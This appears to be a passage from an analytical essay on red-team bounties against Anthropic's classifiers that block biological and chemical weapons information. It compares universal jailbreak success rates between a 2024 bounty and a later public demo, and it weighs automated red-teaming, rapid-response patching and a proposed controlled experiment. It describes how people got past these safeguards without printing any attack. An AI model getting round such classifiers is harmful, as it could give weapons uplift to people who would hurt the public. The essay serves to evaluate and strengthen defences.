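
Instant grading probably helped too. Anthropic reports that participants needed at least 40 rounds of grading to pass the sixth question, although its pass mark was the most lenient of the eight. Participants in 2024 got only one retry per report, so they couldn't have refined an answer this way. Even people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. The figures don't show how many of the four would have succeeded without grades.

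An open contest can also attract talented people whom a selection process misses. In 2024, a language model graded the applications and may have turned away someone who could have won. Experts broke the two-stage system outside the bounty, which shows that skill matters but is little evidence of how the general public would do. Anthropic hasn't said whether any of the demo's winners had also taken part in 2024.

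The narrower domain could have helped either the attackers or the classifier. A way of disguising one chemistry question may well work on the next, but not on a biology question. But a classifier that has to recognise only one subject may learn it better.

The particular questions may have mattered more than their subject. Nine of the 2024 reports answered at least seven of the ten questions at half detail, and only four reports answered the hardest question. If Anthropic had left out the two hardest questions, one of those nine reports might have answered all the remaining ones. No one has published a comparison of how difficult the two sets of questions were.

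Most of the pass marks were stricter in the demo, so they don't explain the result. By Anthropic's figures, the mark was 50% of the helpful-only average in 2024. In the demo, it was between 58% and 91% for seven of the eight questions and 42% for the other, the sixth. The accepted answers averaged at least 59% on every question, so most would probably have passed under the 2024 rule. Percentages from different rubrics are only roughly comparable, though.

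Some of these changes may also have reinforced each other. Grades help an attacker only if some answers get past the classifiers, so instant grading would have helped less against the 2024 prototype than against a more permissive system.

### Could the difference be chance?

Suppose that attackers in both rounds had the same chance of success per hour. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which predicts about 1.28 in the 4,720 hours of the 2024 bounty. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of finding none is then

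e^(−1.28) ≈ 0.28

The counts of strict universal jailbreaks show no clear contrast, since an outcome with a 28% chance is unremarkable. The contrast looks much stronger if we count the four all-level passes. At that rate, we would expect about 5.1 successes in 2024, and the chance of seeing none is only about 0.6%.

These calculations treat the demo's success rate as exact, although nobody can measure a rate precisely from one success, or even four. A fairer test takes the total number of successes as given and asks how often all of them would fall in the demo by luck. For the four passes, the answer is

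(3,700 / (3,700 + 4,720))⁴ ≈ 0.04

The table gives both results for different estimates of the hours.

| Successes in the demo | Demo hours | 2024 hours | Chance of none in 2024, demo rate taken as exact | Chance that all fall in the demo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 universal jailbreak | 3,700 | 4,720 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 1 universal jailbreak | 3,700 | 3,242 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 4 all-level passes | 3,700 | 4,720 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
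| 4 all-level passes | 3,700 | 3,242 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 4 all-level passes | 10,000 | 4,720 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Using the low estimate for 2024, 3,242 hours, makes the contrast noticeably weaker. The choice of figure for the demo's hours affects the contrast even more. The 2024 estimate covers everyone who took part, so a comparable figure for the demo would be higher than the 3,700 hours for the 339 people, though probably well below the 10,000 or more for all users.

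The four successes and the zero were also counted by different standards. Demo participants could use a different jailbreak for each level, but the zero for 2024 refers to single reports. Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports, but they give the best total only at full detail, where it was six of ten questions. The calculation for all-level passes assumes that no participant's pooled reports covered all ten questions at half detail.

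More fundamentally, hours, like the queries in the later rounds, are not independent trials, because people learn which approaches fail and improve the ones that almost work. Each of the four winning entries took at least 33 hours, so 40 hours from one person are far more likely to produce a winning entry than one hour from each of 40 people. The active participants in 2024 averaged about 26 hours, less than any winning entry in the demo took.

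The timing of the successes also suggests that progress accumulated. All four came on the last two of the seven days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each success were equally likely to fall on any day. The prizes announced on the third day may have contributed to the late timing by attracting people who then needed several days to succeed.

Counting people instead of hours avoids part of this problem. In the demo, four of the 339 people who passed question 1 passed every level, while none of the 183 active participants succeeded in 2024. If everyone in both groups had been equally likely to succeed, all four successes would fall in the demo about 18% of the time. But this comparison is biased too, because the 339 were selected for having already passed a question.

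The demo was probably easier to beat, but the two rounds are much weaker evidence of this than the figure of 0.006 suggests. The later campaign is better evidence, at least about permissive classifiers.

### Did the classifiers succeed by making attacks costly?

One can argue that the classifiers worked in both rounds, because they can be useful without stopping every attack, as long as an attack takes enough skill and time to deter most people. Before classifiers, almost anyone could copy a universal jailbreak from the internet. The four winning entries took an average of 50 hours each, and the 339 participants together spent about 925 hours for each success.

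The winners also got less information than an unguarded model would have given them. On seven of the eight questions, the average accepted answer scored between 59% and 75% of the helpful-only average. It scored higher only on the second question. Anthropic concedes that much of this gap probably exists because people moved on as soon as an answer passed. The scores therefore don't show how much detail the same jailbreaks could have produced with more work.

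Fifty hours is short compared with a weapons project, which Anthropic expects to take weeks or months. Someone prepared to spend that long could spend another week on a jailbreak. A beginner would probably need much longer than the winners, who had unusual skill and instant grading, but might avoid most of that work by getting a jailbreak from someone else.

However, a copied jailbreak may still need adjusting for each new question. If that takes hours, as it did for the demo's last question, a project with dozens of questions is still laborious, especially without a grader.

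Automation could reduce the effort of finding jailbreaks much further. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people in bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Both faced the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. Of the 24 combinations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

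Anthropic plans to publish the details later. It compared the best results for each question separately, so the system may not have found one strategy that worked on all eight. A computer can also run many attempts at once, so it may do far more work in 48 hours than a person could. Still, estimates of human effort no longer show how much effort a well-equipped attacker would need.

### Did they fail because the public beat them?

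The opposite view is that a defence against universal jailbreaks failed if five people could get past it within a week, because a real service stays open for months or years and an attacker needs to succeed only once. This is correct by the strict standard that a single universal jailbreak counts as failure.

Anthropic's main reply is that the demo was easier to attack than a real service, where attackers don't get instant grades and the company can monitor users and patch weaknesses. But the demo's classifiers may have been stronger than the ones Anthropic later deployed. In May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the earlier red-teaming and had a lower target for false positives, and warned that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the earlier results implied. The demo cannot show whether any loss of robustness outweighs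 the benefit of monitoring.

Calling the result a failure also does not establish how much harm the jailbreak could have done. A universal jailbreak that is patched after two days is much less useful to someone with a months-long project than one that works all year.

### Does patching matter more than the first defence?

A third view is that people will eventually break any fixed classifier, so a company should concentrate on detecting jailbreaks and patching them quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* (November 2024), before the demo. They noted that people had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. Three of the five researchers also worked on the Constitutional Classifiers paper.

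Researchers tested how well a defence could adapt after seeing very few attacks. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known types of jailbreak. They then used jailbreak proliferation, the method Anthropic later applied to its bounty data, to produce up to 1,000 variations per type. They trained an input classifier on these variations and harmless prompts, then tested it on new attacks of the same types and on modified versions it had not been trained on.

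Averaged over three guarded models, the patched classifier reduced the success rate of the familiar attack types by a factor of more than 240 and that of the modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose very little. With 1,000 variations per type, about 1.3% of the attacks in the two tests combined succeeded after the patch, compared with about 12% without variations.

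Peng and colleagues chose the modified attacks in advance, so their experiment didn't include an attacker who could study the patched classifier and respond. They acknowledge that people who know how the patches work may be able to design attacks around them. They also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which can be the hardest part.

Later evidence suggests that a company can patch some jailbreaks quickly. In Anthropic's 2025 test on prompts from the first bounty, retraining took less than an hour and reduced the success rate of later attacks about 20-fold. In 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique during the 19 days when Claude Fable 5 was off the market, though negotiations with the government may have accounted for much of that time. Other attacks take longer to fix. An encoded jailbreak from government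 testers led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. The most direct evidence would be how long individual jailbreaks stayed usable, which Anthropic does not appear to have published.

The more often new jailbreaks appear, the faster a company has to patch them. Suppose 100 skilled people each spend ten hours a week attacking a service, and a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours of their combined work, as in the demo. They would find a new one about every 26 days. If they publish each one immediately and the company takes three days to notice and patch it, a working public jailbreak would exist about 12% of the time. If the company takes ten days, one would exist about 38% of the time. Anthropic expected one to exist at most 10% to 20% of the time.

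If finding a universal jailbreak took only 925 hours of combined effort, a new one would appear about every six and a half days. If they appeared at regular intervals, one would be available nearly half the time even if Anthropic patched each in three days. Patching works best when jailbreaks are already hard to find, so it can't replace a strong classifier.

Secret jailbreaks are a bigger problem for this approach. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would find one well before bounty hunters and other jailbreakers did. The demo gives some reason to doubt this, because only four of 339 people passed every level, so others may not soon rediscover a talented attacker's method. Offline monitoring could still detect the method's use, but only if its classifiers recognise what the live ones missed.

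Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits harms that require many interactions. If a single answer can cause serious damage, a patch comes too late. They also say it matters whether people usually try a jailbreak on minor requests first, because those attempts give the company a chance to notice the jailbreak.

The claim that every fixed classifier will eventually be broken is also hard to test without a time limit. The prototype withstood two months of the 2024 bounty, and nobody has reported a longer attempt on it. The claim is false for a system that refuses every request, but it is more plausible for classifiers permissive enough to deploy, and the later rounds support it for those. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

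### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would give everyone the same guarded model, classifiers, questions, grader, prizes and time limit. Anthropic could recruit one group by invitation and another through open registration. Within each group, it would randomly assign half the participants to receive instant grades and the other half to receive one retry per report.

| | One retry per report | Instant grades |
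|---|---|---|
| Invited participants | Closest to the 2024 rules | Shows the effect of grading on invited people |
| Open registration | Shows the effect of opening the contest | Closest to the demo's rules |

Random assignment would make comparing the columns a fair test of feedback. Comparing the rows would show how the two crowds differ but not why, because people who apply for an invitation may have more experience or more free time.

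To test the classifiers themselves, Anthropic could train two versions on the same constitution, one with a threshold as strict as the prototype's and one with a threshold suitable for a product. Running the experiment on both would also show whether instant grades help more against a permissive system.

Universal jailbreaks are too rare to be the only measure. In the demo, about 1.2% of the 339 participants passed every level. Each group would need about 1,500 people of similar skill to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 0.3% at the 5% significance level. Recording how many questions each person got the model to answer, and how many hours each answer took, would give useful results with far fewer people. The analysis should treat people or teams as the units, not hours. Participants would have to agree not to share methods between groups, because one shared jailbreak could erase the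 difference between them.

The same design could test patching. Some participants would attack classifiers that never change, while others would attack versions that Anthropic updates after each verified report. The main measures would be how long each jailbreak keeps working and how long its inventor takes to restore it after a patch.

Anthropic's automated system could make a first version of the experiment much cheaper. When Anthropic compared the system with the bounties, it kept the questions and classifiers the same and changed the attacker. It could now run the same automated attacker many times, with and without instant grades, against strict and permissive thresholds. The full experiment would still need people, because they may use feedback differently and find attacks the system misses.
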